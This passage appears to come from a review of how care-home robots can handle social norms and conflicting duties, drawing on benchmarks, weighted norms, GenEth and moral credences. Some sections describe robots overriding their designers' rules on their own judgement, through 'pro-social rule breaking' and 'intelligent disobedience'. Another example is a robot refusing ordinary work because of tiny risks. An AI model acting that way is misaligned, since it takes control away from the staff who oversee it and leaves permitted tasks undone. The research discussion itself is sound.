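The general norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries on which behaviour people consider normal, expected or taboo in various settings. A search program picked five entries to match the task, the location and the visible objects. These norms raised compliance by only three points, while human-written descriptions of the relevant facts raised it by more than 45. At the road, for example, the description included the marked crossing between the planner and its destination, but not the norm that one ought to use it. With these descriptions, compliance came within about three points of the level reached with the specific rule, so Gemini could usually work out the norm once somebody had pointed to the right facts.

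Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble identifying the relevant evidence in a picture than retrieving general norms. That is the most plausible reading, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers did not check separately whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so a better search might have helped more. The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm was at stake and chose which facts to include, so they did most of the noticing for the models. In the bedroom scenes they also told the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open. In a care home, nobody will be there to write "the woman by the bed is a visitor" before each delivery.

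A model might write the notes instead. Zhao and colleagues trained a small one, NormPredictor, on 1,100 artificial pictures, each paired with two sentences about what was in the scene and which norm applied. Its notes identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of the test scenes and more than doubled Gemini's compliance. McKeever and Ridge would predict roughly this result, because the training pictures covered the same eleven kinds of task as the test and so gave the model a stable pattern to learn. It is unknown how well NormPredictor would do on other kinds of task.

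Its results also show that recognising a norm does not guarantee acting on it. In the bedroom scenes, NormPredictor identified the right norm 94 per cent of the time, but Gemini both respected the norm and helped find the ball only 16 per cent of the time.

### Keeping the norm and losing the goal

Guidance changed both how often the planners failed and how they failed. A language model sorted the failures by cause, including overlooking the norm, breaking the norm to reach the goal, and giving up the goal to follow the norm. The figures are percentages of all trials with the three planners.

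| | No guidance | Category | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 79.7% | 65.5% | 49.4% |
| Overlooked the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Sacrificed one to the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Conflicts between norm and goal therefore rose from about 9 per cent of failures to about 44 per cent, partly because other kinds of failure became rarer. Conflicts also became more common in absolute terms, because a planner must take a norm into account before it can fail by following the norm and giving up on the task.

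In one task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions. Some people nearby are deep in conversation, and another person is free. When the planners received the rule against interrupting, compliance rose from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which they both kept the norm and reached the goal fell from 56 to 42.7 per cent. In half of all trials with the rule, they interrupted nobody but never asked anyone for directions. Similarly, a care-home robot with a rule against discussing medicine in front of visitors might leave without giving a resident their tablet, whereas a nurse would ask the visitor to step outside for a minute. Whoever writes such a rule should include a way for the robot to complete its task.

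The failure labels are only approximate. One of the researchers checked 120 of them while able to see the model's answer, and agreed with 97. The main scores do not depend on these labels.

All the scenes are synthetic, and the planners choose from a menu of actions without controlling an arm or coping with a noisy microphone. Zhao and colleagues add that their norms are neither exhaustive nor universal across cultures. Each task also ends after at most three rounds of planning, which is too short for any relationship to develop. A robot that works in a care home for a year could learn that the woman by the bed is the resident's sister and comes every Tuesday. Knowing this might make its judgement better than these scores suggest, though the robot would also have many more chances to make mistakes.

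### Working out what someone means

Norms also help people understand each other. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, give the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one is clean and two have old coffee in them. The speaker probably wants the clean one, but if people are clearing up after an event, she may well mean the dirty ones. At the bedside, a similar ambiguity can make it unclear whether a resident has refused her medication. If she says "take that away" when her tablet and her dirty plate are on the same tray, she may mean only the plate.

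The researchers wrote 120 scenes of this type and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes where the object they expected won or tied the vote. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 written scenes, covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Twelve language models averaged about 44 per cent on these, and the best, GPT-4.1, scored 57 per cent. Restating each scene in formal logic barely changed the average. When the researchers also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 reached 99.6 per cent.

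A list of norms helped enormously here but hardly at all in NormAct, probably because this list was short and contained exactly the norms that settled the scenes, whereas NormBank has entries for every sort of occasion. The written scenes also labelled each mug as clean or dirty, so the models did not have to spot anything in a picture. This favours robots with narrow jobs, because a household can write them a short list and fit sensors for the few facts it mentions.

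The scores without a list understate how well the models did. Depending on the norm, only 31 to 65 per cent of people's answers picked the expected object alone, and many people ticked other objects as well. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable interpretations. By design, the test also didn't allow clarifying questions, although a robot could ask "Do you mean the plate?" instead of guessing. Most of the models were small, and even GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

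### Results from newer models

Two other studies from 2026 used more recent models, with mixed results. For *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view, 223 of them real photographs. Human annotators judged whether particular next actions would be proper, considering things like privacy, politeness and sensitivity to people's feelings. Fetching water in someone else's glass, for instance, completes the task but ignores whose glass it is. The models did worse than people, but they improved consistently when given social knowledge.

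This result need not contradict the finding that retrieved norms barely helped Gemini, because the tasks differed. Fang and colleagues named an action and asked the model whether it was proper, which directed its attention to what might be wrong with the action. The planners in NormAct had to identify possible problems without being asked about them, which makes general knowledge harder to apply.

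Kilov and colleagues are more optimistic. They had eight current models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short written cases, then repeated the exercise after adding an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. These distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Earlier studies, including one by some of the same researchers, reached more pessimistic conclusions about how models cope with irrelevant material.

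The method measures consistency, not correctness, so a model that overlooks the same feature both times still scores well. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models pick out the right features in the clean cases. They also asked the models outright for the morally relevant features, which a robot's instructions normally don't do.

A care home could have its robot's software put that question to the model before every delivery. The closest thing to this in NormAct is the category reminder. It even hinted at where to look, yet the planners still broke the norm in more than half of trials. Asking the question takes little effort and is worthwhile, but the robot may still say the name of the drug in front of a visitor by the bed.

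## Ranking and weighing conflicting norms

Even a robot that notices everything relevant may face a norm conflict, in which no available action satisfies every norm that applies. For example, if a resident refuses her heart tablet and asks the robot to keep this private, its rules on reporting and privacy conflict. Designers can settle such conflicts before the robot starts work by deciding which norms take priority. They can use some rules to filter out actions, give every norm a weight, or have a program work out the priorities from ethicists' verdicts.

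### Filtering out forbidden actions

A robot that uses rules as a filter first removes every action that breaks a rule, then picks the remaining action with the best expected outcome. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk from the missed dose, the best option was telling the nurse, with an expected harm of 3. Hiding the tablet in the resident's yoghurt might have an expected harm of 1, because it usually works and she probably won't notice. A robot that considers only outcomes would therefore hide the tablet, but one whose filter forbids deception would rule that out and tell the nurse.

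*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a normative supervisor, a separate module that filters the actions available to a program that learns by trial and error. The supervisor translates the program's observations into logical facts, works out which norms apply and removes the actions that don't comply. The program can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action rules out all the others.

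In the heart tablet case, the filter leaves no legal action. The duty to report rules out everything except telling the nurse, including standing still, and the request for privacy rules that out too. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, the robot then has to choose an illegal action. A filter only sorts actions into legal and illegal, so it cannot show which illegal action is least bad. If the designer has the robot fall back on expected results, the robot will hide the tablet in the yoghurt after all. Choosing a fallback action in advance would be safer, such as asking the nurse to visit the resident without saying why.

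The same work describes a second failure, in which a legal action makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, the robot might promise to keep a refusal private before checking which tablet the resident is refusing. The promise breaks no rule, but if the tablet is the heart drug, the robot must break either the promise or the reporting rule. To prevent this, the filter has to look several steps ahead.

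Filters are also better at stopping a robot than at making it act. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the robot must check a plan against the relevant norms before running it, so it never does anything it believes is forbidden. But this design treats obligations as permissions, so a robot that ought to tell the nurse would only be allowed to. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argue that simply blocking unacceptable behaviour often restricts machines more than necessary.

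A care home can write a filter without assigning numerical values, and residents can read it. The filter is most reliable when it only prohibits actions, such as using force or deceiving someone. A robot can obey any number of these prohibitions at once by waiting, so it always has a permitted option. Once the home adds obligations, it also has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

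### Weighing the cost of broken norms

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) let a robot suspend a norm temporarily but penalize it for doing so. Their simulated robot vacuums two rooms while a simulated human wanders between them and makes messes. The robot has four norms to follow, a battery that runs down, and limited "health" that it cannot restore.

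| Norm | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | Duty | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | Social | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | Safety | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | Moral | 40,000 |

The norms are written in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always", "at some future time" and "until" to ordinary logic. For instance, the cleaning norm requires that the rooms always be clean. A program turns each norm into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and tracks whether the robot is complying.

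The robot's surroundings are modelled as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another. The probabilities matter because the human has a 12.5 per cent chance of changing rooms at each step, and the robot cannot know when this will happen.

Logic alone would not be enough here. In standard deontic logic, a single conflict between obligations implies that everything is obligatory, which at the bedside would include forcing the tablet into the resident's mouth. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by having the robot decide at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm. When it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton pauses and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total cost is

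Violation cost = Σ γ^t × W_t

where W_t is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step t, and γ is 0.99, so each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The robot looks for the way of acting with the lowest expected total. If it has other goals, it pursues them only through actions that keep this total as low as possible.

When the robot had only the cleaning norm, it vacuumed for as long as it could and then recharged. It had to suspend the norm each time it recharged, but if its battery had run out, it could never have cleaned again.

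In the second test, vacuuming a puddle would have damaged the robot, which carried a penalty of 200. The puddle would evaporate in three steps, so the penalty for waiting was 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97. The robot waited, and cleaned the other room if the human made a mess there.

The third test replaced the puddle with broken glass, and the robot had no way to warn the human. Leaving the glass for even one step had an expected cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up and accepted the damage, which had a cost of 200.

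In the last test, the robot could warn the human, who was on the phone. The call had an 80 per cent chance of still being in progress when the robot arrived, so interrupting had an expected penalty of about 4. Never cleaning up the glass added a penalty of 100. The total of about 104 was less than the penalty of 200 for damage, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass on the floor.

Most people would agree with the first three decisions, but the fourth is odd because it depended on γ, which has nothing to do with glass or telephones. If γ had been 0.995, the penalty for never cleaning up would have been 200 instead of 100, and the robot would have vacuumed up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

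The designers have to supply the norms, the weights and all the probabilities in the chart. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows these probabilities exactly, but robots rarely do. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, and 20 norms in more than a million.

Weights do handle some situations well. Suppose the robot must not name a drug in front of a visitor, and must tell the resident afterwards if it does. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) notes that with any positive weights, breaking both norms carries a larger penalty than breaking only the first, so a robot that has named the drug still has a reason to tell her. When many norms interact, however, designers have to choose the weights with care. Writing the norms in logic also makes the robot's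 choices easier to explain. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* presents a method for generating these explanations automatically, though only in environments without chance events.

### Learning priorities from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use ethicists' judgments about particular cases to rank duties. They start from Ross's prima facie duties and look for a principle that a machine can use to decide which should take priority when duties conflict. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that questions an ethicist about cases and derives such a principle from the answers.

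Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. An earlier paper, *GENETH*, applies the method to whether a robot should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. In the first case, missing the dose will harm the patient. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. Notifying is therefore 2 points better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on respecting autonomy, and the ethicist says the robot should notify the overseer.

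In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist said not to notify. The ethicist at first entered only the benefit, so GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit and prompted the ethicist to confirm it. The ethicist rejected that duty and, when prompted for what else favoured not notifying, added respect for autonomy.

In the third case, the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist said to notify. The scores were the same as in the second case but the verdict was the opposite, so GenEth reported a contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by scoring the larger benefit as 2 instead of 1. The table shows how much better notifying scores than not notifying in each case.

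| Result of taking the medicine | Harm prevented | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| Large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

To find a principle, GenEth starts with one so general that it prefers every action to every other. It also creates a false version of each case by swapping the two actions. It then raises the minimum scores that the principle requires until the principle rejects all the false cases, adding an alternative clause whenever this would exclude a true one. After these three cases, the principle prefers one action to another if the first meets any of these conditions:

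1. It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
2. It provides at least 3 points more benefit.
3. It is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

In a fourth case, the medicine has a small benefit and the patient doesn't respond. The ethicist says the overseer should be told, which contradicts the verdict on the second case. Adding a duty to maximise interaction resolved this contradiction. A patient's silence is therefore different from a refusal, a distinction the home's written rules also had to make.

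Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons put an earlier principle of this kind into a Nao robot. A doctor enters when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes, reminds the patient when the principle favours a reminder, and emails the overseer only once the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. It therefore waits longer to report a refusal when a missed dose would take a day to do harm than when it would take an hour. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports a later version, in simulation and on a real robot.

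Anderson and Anderson stress in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that the principle determines the best action, not just which actions are acceptable, as a filter would. Their imagined robot fetches a book that a resident cannot reach, because nothing else would do more good at that moment.

### How well the learned principles work

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles on 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the same questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system.

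This result is less impressive than it looks. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, which is very close to the problem of the refused tablet. The test also did not check whether a robot at the bedside could work out the right scores.

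A principle learned from a few cases can also have strange gaps. Suppose two actions are equal except that one scores a point higher on preventing harm. That action is preferable under the principle's first condition, but the other is preferable under the third, so the robot would treat them as equally good and might choose either. The Andersons call verdicts on new cases provisional for this kind of reason, and further cases would close the gap.

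It is harder to tell whether the principle has the right form. A weighted sum that gives harm a weight of 2, benefit 1 and autonomy 1.5 produces the same three verdicts. But suppose the patient has forbidden the robot to tell anyone, and the ethicist doubles the autonomy scores. The weighted sum is then 2 × 2 − 1.5 × 4 = −2, so the robot should not notify. Under GenEth's principle, it should still notify, because preventing harm is enough by itself. Anderson and Anderson rejected weighted sums because they had proved in 2006 that such sums cannot capture how duties interact. But the three verdicts fit both approaches, so an ethicist would have to judge more cases to decide between them.

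In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all (this is not the Hooker who wrote about consequentialism). They argue that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's. Their evidence on professionals is indirect, since the work they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. They also point out that the system has no answer where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not decide such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose anyway, because not choosing is also a choice. This is a serious problem for a robot working alone, but less serious if the robot can call a nurse.

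Hooker and Kim's strongest objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company, to boost its share price, gives false testimony that sends a manager to prison for a fraud she didn't commit. If 10,000 people each gain one point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the gain. If only one person gained, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the importance of her autonomy should depend on how many people gain from violating it.

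GenEth's medication principle is even more vulnerable to this objection than they suggest, because a large enough benefit satisfies the second condition whatever happens to autonomy. If an ethicist entered the manager's case, however, GenEth would detect a contradiction. Its conditions set only minimum scores, so if a benefit of 4 points is enough to override someone's autonomy, any larger benefit is too. The ethicist would have to add a new distinction, such as whether the benefit goes to the person being overruled. But GenEth can detect the problem only if someone thinks of the case and enters it.

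### Strict ranking or weights

A strict ranking, which engineers call lexicographic, never trades a higher norm for lower ones. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) defines this ranking for two lists of costs, u and v, with the most important cost first. List u is better if u_j < v_j at some position j and the two lists are equal at every earlier position. The robot compares its options on the top norm and considers the next norm only if the options tie.

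Suppose a resident who has refused her heart tablet now looks faint. The nurse is on her way, and the robot ought to stay until the nurse arrives. Leaving the resident has a weight of 100. If the robot stays, it will deliver the other residents' newspapers late, and each late newspaper has a weight of 1.

| Late newspapers if it stays | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Decision with weights | Decision with strict ranking |
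|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | Stay | Stay |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | Stay | Stay |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | Leave | Stay |

With weights, the robot leaves the resident as soon as more than 100 newspapers would be late. Under a strict ranking, it stays no matter how many newspapers are waiting, because leaving would abandon one resident and staying would abandon none. For a robot at the bedside, leaving is clearly wrong. Each of the 110 people loses very little by waiting, and hardly any of them would want their newspaper on time if it meant abandoning a resident. The home could raise the weight to 1,000, but a robot with enough deliveries would still leave.

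The vacuum-cleaning robot's weights largely avoid this problem. Because later steps count for less, the total penalty for breaking its other three norms at every step forever is at most 20,600, which is less than the 40,000 for one immediate injury. For certain and immediate injuries, the weights therefore have the same effect as ranking the moral norm strictly above the others. But the robot can still accept a small risk of injury to clean the rooms, because leaving them dirty forever carries a penalty of 100, the same as the expected penalty for a 1 in 400 chance of an immediate injury.

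Strictly ranking norms handles small risks badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee by car and may refuse because driving could violate a higher requirement not to kill. Similarly, a newspaper delivery robot that ranks avoiding injury first would stay parked, since it always has some chance of knocking someone over in the corridor. Staying parked is a mistake for a delivery robot, and weighting the norms instead would let it work at a sensible speed.

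Designers can keep the ranking and treat small differences in risk as ties, as Bremner and colleagues did for the robot that protected people from danger. But small differences can add up. A robot that compares only neighbouring speeds may treat each slight increase as equally safe, and after twenty increases it could be driving dangerously fast. The robot should therefore compare each option with the safest one available.

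Rankings also fail when a trivial breach of a higher norm outweighs a disastrous breach of a lower one. *Robot Be Good* recounts a 1976 Asimov story in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-protection, so the robot has to obey, however pointless the order. Ranking harm prevention and privacy would cause the same problem in a care home. The robot would report a refused vitamin, despite the negligible risk, if harm prevention came first, and would keep quiet about a refused heart drug if privacy did.

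Decisions about reporting need weights, or thresholds like GenEth's, because both the harm and the loss of privacy come in degrees. But a robot that brings tablets has no good reason to weigh force or deception against convenience, so the home can rank the ban on both above everything else. A delivery robot can use weights to settle most trade-offs between punctuality and small inconveniences, while keeping to a strict speed limit near people.

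*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes earlier work that ranks groups of rules strictly and uses weights only within each group. This limits the damage a badly chosen weight can do. It also leaves fewer weights to choose, which matters because people easily misread weights and a weight that works in one scenario may not work in another. Some designers therefore let the weights change with the situation.

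Residents and staff could decide the order of the groups of norms at a meeting, since they don't need mathematics to agree that the robot must never trick anyone into taking a tablet. They would find it much harder to agree on a weight for privacy, so each resident could have her own weight, but the order of the groups would stay the same for everyone.

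## Letting the situation decide which method governs

A robot with fixed weights or a fixed ranking treats its norms the same way every evening. Several designs instead let the situation change how much rules or predicted outcomes count. Such a robot might report one refused tablet because a rule requires it, but not report another because reporting would do no good. Because the care home depends on what makes the robot switch between methods, staff need to be able to check afterwards whether it switched when it should have. The resident also needs to be able to predict the switch, or she cannot know whether her refusal will stay private.

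### Rules until they run out

The simplest way to switch between methods comes from Hare's division of moral thinking into an intuitive and a critical level. Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a machine with both levels. It acts on rules wherever it has them. If they don't settle the matter, and it has enough time and information, it calculates which action would produce the most happiness, then adds a rule for similar cases. Lucas and Comstock (2015) proposed the reverse order, in which the machine calculates first and falls back on rules when time is short.

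A robot that follows Bauer's order is easier to predict. Staff can read the rules, and they know the robot won't start calculating in a case the rules already settle. In the reverse order, whether the robot followed its rule about refusals would depend on how busy it was.

Hooker wants people to live mostly by rules, but he opposes settling conflicts between rules by calculating utility, because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that a definite way of settling conflicts could increase their confidence. That is plausible if conflicts are rare, but they are so common in bedside care that calculation would decide many of the cases a resident cares about most.

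The machine also has to detect when no rule covers a case. If a resident secretly spits out a tablet, for instance, the machine would not start the calculation. When a rule does cover the case but gives a bad result, the machine still follows it. Bauer's design therefore helps much more with gaps in the rules than with mistakes in them.

New rules need checking too. Suppose a resident is on the phone and asks the robot to leave her pill on the bedside table. No rule covers this, and the robot correctly calculates that she will take it. If it then stores the rule "leave the pill when a resident asks", it will also leave pills for residents who forget to take them or whose roommates pick them up. The home could let the robot act on its calculation once but require a nurse to approve the rule before the robot uses it.

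### Breaking a rule for someone else's benefit

A robot needs permission to break bad rules. Morrison (2006), who studied rule-breaking at work, gave the name pro-social rule breaking to intentionally breaking a rule to benefit others. It made up 60 per cent of the rule-breaking people reported in her study. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, argue that robots need a similar ability because designers cannot foresee every exception. In one of their examples, a care robot cannot tell whether an old person is asleep or unconscious, so protecting her privacy may endanger her. Adding an exception for anyone who has not moved for ten minutes would only create another rule that does not cover every case.

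Ramanayake and colleagues don't want machines to break a rule for every small gain, because a self-driving car that did so would be reckless. To find out when people think breaking a rule is worthwhile, they gave participants a dilemma about Covid-19 vaccines. The rule was to vaccinate only people at high risk, but giving a dose to a celebrity might persuade many others to accept the vaccine. Neither strict rule-following nor maximising the total benefit fully explained the answers, so designers cannot simply adopt either method.

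They also suggest that if a robot repeatedly tries to override the same rule, its designers should consider whether the rule is wrong. A home could use this idea while still having the robot follow every rule. The robot would log each violation it would have chosen, and staff could review the log every month.

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated such a robot and gave it a problem very close to the refused tablet. A resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it without taking her medicine. Two rules require the robot to obey the resident's instructions and to report her to a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Instead of reporting her, it can remind her again or log the missed dose for a care worker who reviews the records several times a week.

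The robot may break a rule only if two conditions hold. First, it compares the situation with example cases judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care, and the three most similar cases must support the action. Second, the action must fit the robot's "character", which consists of adjustable settings for how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, how much it gives to her wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. The more weight a robot gives to autonomy, for instance, the less an action has to benefit the resident's autonomy to justify breaking a rule. The same two checks can also stop the robot from doing something the rules allow.

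Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in six cases. The simulated resident never took her medicine.

| Medicine | Doses already missed | Autonomy, low risk | Autonomy, high risk | Balanced | Wellbeing, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs | Reminds, then logs | Reminds, then reports |
| Painkiller | 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
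| Blood pressure drug | 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure drug | 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin | 0 or 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

Character made no difference in the most dangerous cases, because the practitioner's judgements supported the reporting rule there. This is a good feature of the design, since even a manager who sets the robot to value autonomy as highly as possible cannot stop it from reporting about insulin.

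The results for the painkiller are less reassuring. After two missed doses, the balanced robot rejected logging because it would harm the resident's wellbeing too much, and rejected reporting because it would reduce her autonomy too much. It therefore kept nagging her to take a painkiller she didn't want, although the practitioner would have logged the missed dose. When every option fails some threshold, the robot can end up choosing the one whose failure is least visible, as it did here.

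Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings average 4.1, and the lowest, a 2, went to the balanced robot for nagging. But the ethicists were told to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so the ratings partly measure whether each robot behaved in keeping with its settings. One ethicist gave both autonomy-minded robots only a 3 for reporting a patient who had missed two doses of a blood pressure drug. The ethicist thought robots with such extreme characters should have overruled the expert, whereas a patient's family might have rated the same behaviour a 5.

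The robot's decisions are fairly easy to check afterwards. Its log lists the example cases behind each decision, so a nurse who disagrees can find the judgement responsible and change it. The decisions are harder to predict. Staff can be confident about what the robot will do with insulin, but for a painkiller they would need to know the settings, the thresholds and which old cases the software will treat as similar. One practitioner supplied all the judgements, so the robot may also have learned that person's habits. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the simulation and do not intend it for real use.

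*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related design for care homes called intelligent disobedience, in which the robot deliberates over decisions that may have ethical implications instead of simply obeying.

### Trusting a theory less where it is unreliable

A robot can combine several ethical theories and shift weight between them instead of switching from one to another. The weight it gives each theory, between 0 and 1, is called a moral credence. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) start with credences that reflect how many people support each theory, then adjust them to the situation.

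In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms, one containing an unconscious patient and the other containing insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin, and 0.4 in deontology, represented by a rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger. But the value of the insulin depends on whether the blockade continues, and a small robot has neither the time nor the computing power to make that political forecast well.

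One of their two formulas for adjusting credences is

c_x(t) = α × min(g_1(x, t), …, g_m(x, t), c(t))

Here c(t) is the starting credence in theory t, and c_x(t) is the adjusted credence for judging action x. Each g is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well theory t works for judging action x, given one feature of the context, such as limited computing power. The formula takes the smallest value among the g's and c(t). The constant α scales the results so that the credences for each action add up to 1.

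In the insulin room, utilitarianism gets a g of only 0.1 because its forecast is unreliable, so its credence drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the smaller of the two numbers. Deontology doesn't depend on the forecast, so its g is 1 and its credence stays at 0.4. Scaling 0.1 and 0.4 to add up to 1 gives credences of 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology. In the patient's room, both theories have a g of 1, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

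The robot multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. Utilitarianism gives the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, while deontology gives them 0 and 3. The patient's room has the higher total with or without the adjustment. The adjustment would change the decision only if deontology gave the patient's room a lower score, such as 1.

| Deontology's score for the patient's room | Credences | Insulin room | Patient's room | Choice |
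|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Original | 0.6 | 1.2 | Patient |
| 3 | Adjusted | 0.2 | 1.2 | Patient |
| 1 | Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | Insulin |
| 1 | Adjusted | 0.2 | 0.4 | Patient |

With a score of 3, even unadjusted credences favour the patient unless the credence in deontology is below 0.25. The scores can therefore matter more than the context, and Szabo and Modgil leave open how to assign them.

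The choice of formula also matters. Szabo and Modgil's other formula multiplies the starting credence by all the g values. For the insulin room, this gives credences of about 0.13 and 0.87, close to the first result. But if three separate features each give utilitarianism a g of 0.5 and do not affect deontology, multiplying reduces the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.16, while the minimum reduces it only to 0.56. Szabo and Modgil call the minimum the risk-averse option, yet here three separate reasons for doubt barely change its result. They do not claim that people adjust their credences either way, or that robots should.

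Context can also be a reason to rely less on a rule. Szabo and Modgil imagine a rescue robot that sees a bystander cutting into someone's throat to perform an emergency tracheostomy, and intervenes because its rule is to prevent injury. They would reduce the credence given to the rule in a new situation like this.

A sufficiently strange situation may make both rules and predictions unreliable, but the rescaled weights won't show this. If both theories get a g of 0.1, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4 again, while taking the minimum and rescaling gives 0.5 and 0.5. Before rescaling, the weights add up to only 0.1 with multiplication or 0.2 with the minimum, instead of 1. A care-home robot could use a total that low as a signal to call a nurse.

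This works only if someone or something supplies the 0.1. A robot that lacks the computing power to forecast the end of a blockade may be just as bad at judging how unreliable its forecast is. If engineers set the figure in advance for each kind of prediction, using records of how often such predictions had been right, staff could check it more easily and work out beforehand when the robot would stop relying on its predictions.

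### When every theory prefers the other action

Szabo and Modgil prove that when each action has its own credences, the robot may choose one action over another that every one of its theories ranks higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another if every theory does.

Their example replaces deontology with a two-level utilitarian theory that has a rule to save lives wherever possible. The rule applies to the patient. No rule covers the insulin, so the theory has to calculate. The robot now has so little computing power that every calculation gets a g of 0.1, while the rule gets 1. The multiplying formula gives these results:

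| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism's score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism's score | 4 | 3 |
| Credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the insulin higher, but the robot saves the patient. With the minimum-based formula, the insulin would score 2.5 and the patient 2.4, but some other figures would make that formula also select the option both theories rank lower.

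The proof assumes that every theory scores action b above action a, but that one theory's score for a is higher than another theory's score for b. In the example, two-level utilitarianism gives the patient's room a 3, and act utilitarianism gives the insulin room a 1. Because each action has its own credences, a suitable context can put nearly all the weight for a on the first theory and nearly all the weight for b on the second. The totals are then close to those two scores, so a gets the higher total. Szabo and Modgil complete the proof by showing that, for either formula and any set of credences, some context produces those credences.

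They argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox and therefore not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. As they describe it, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

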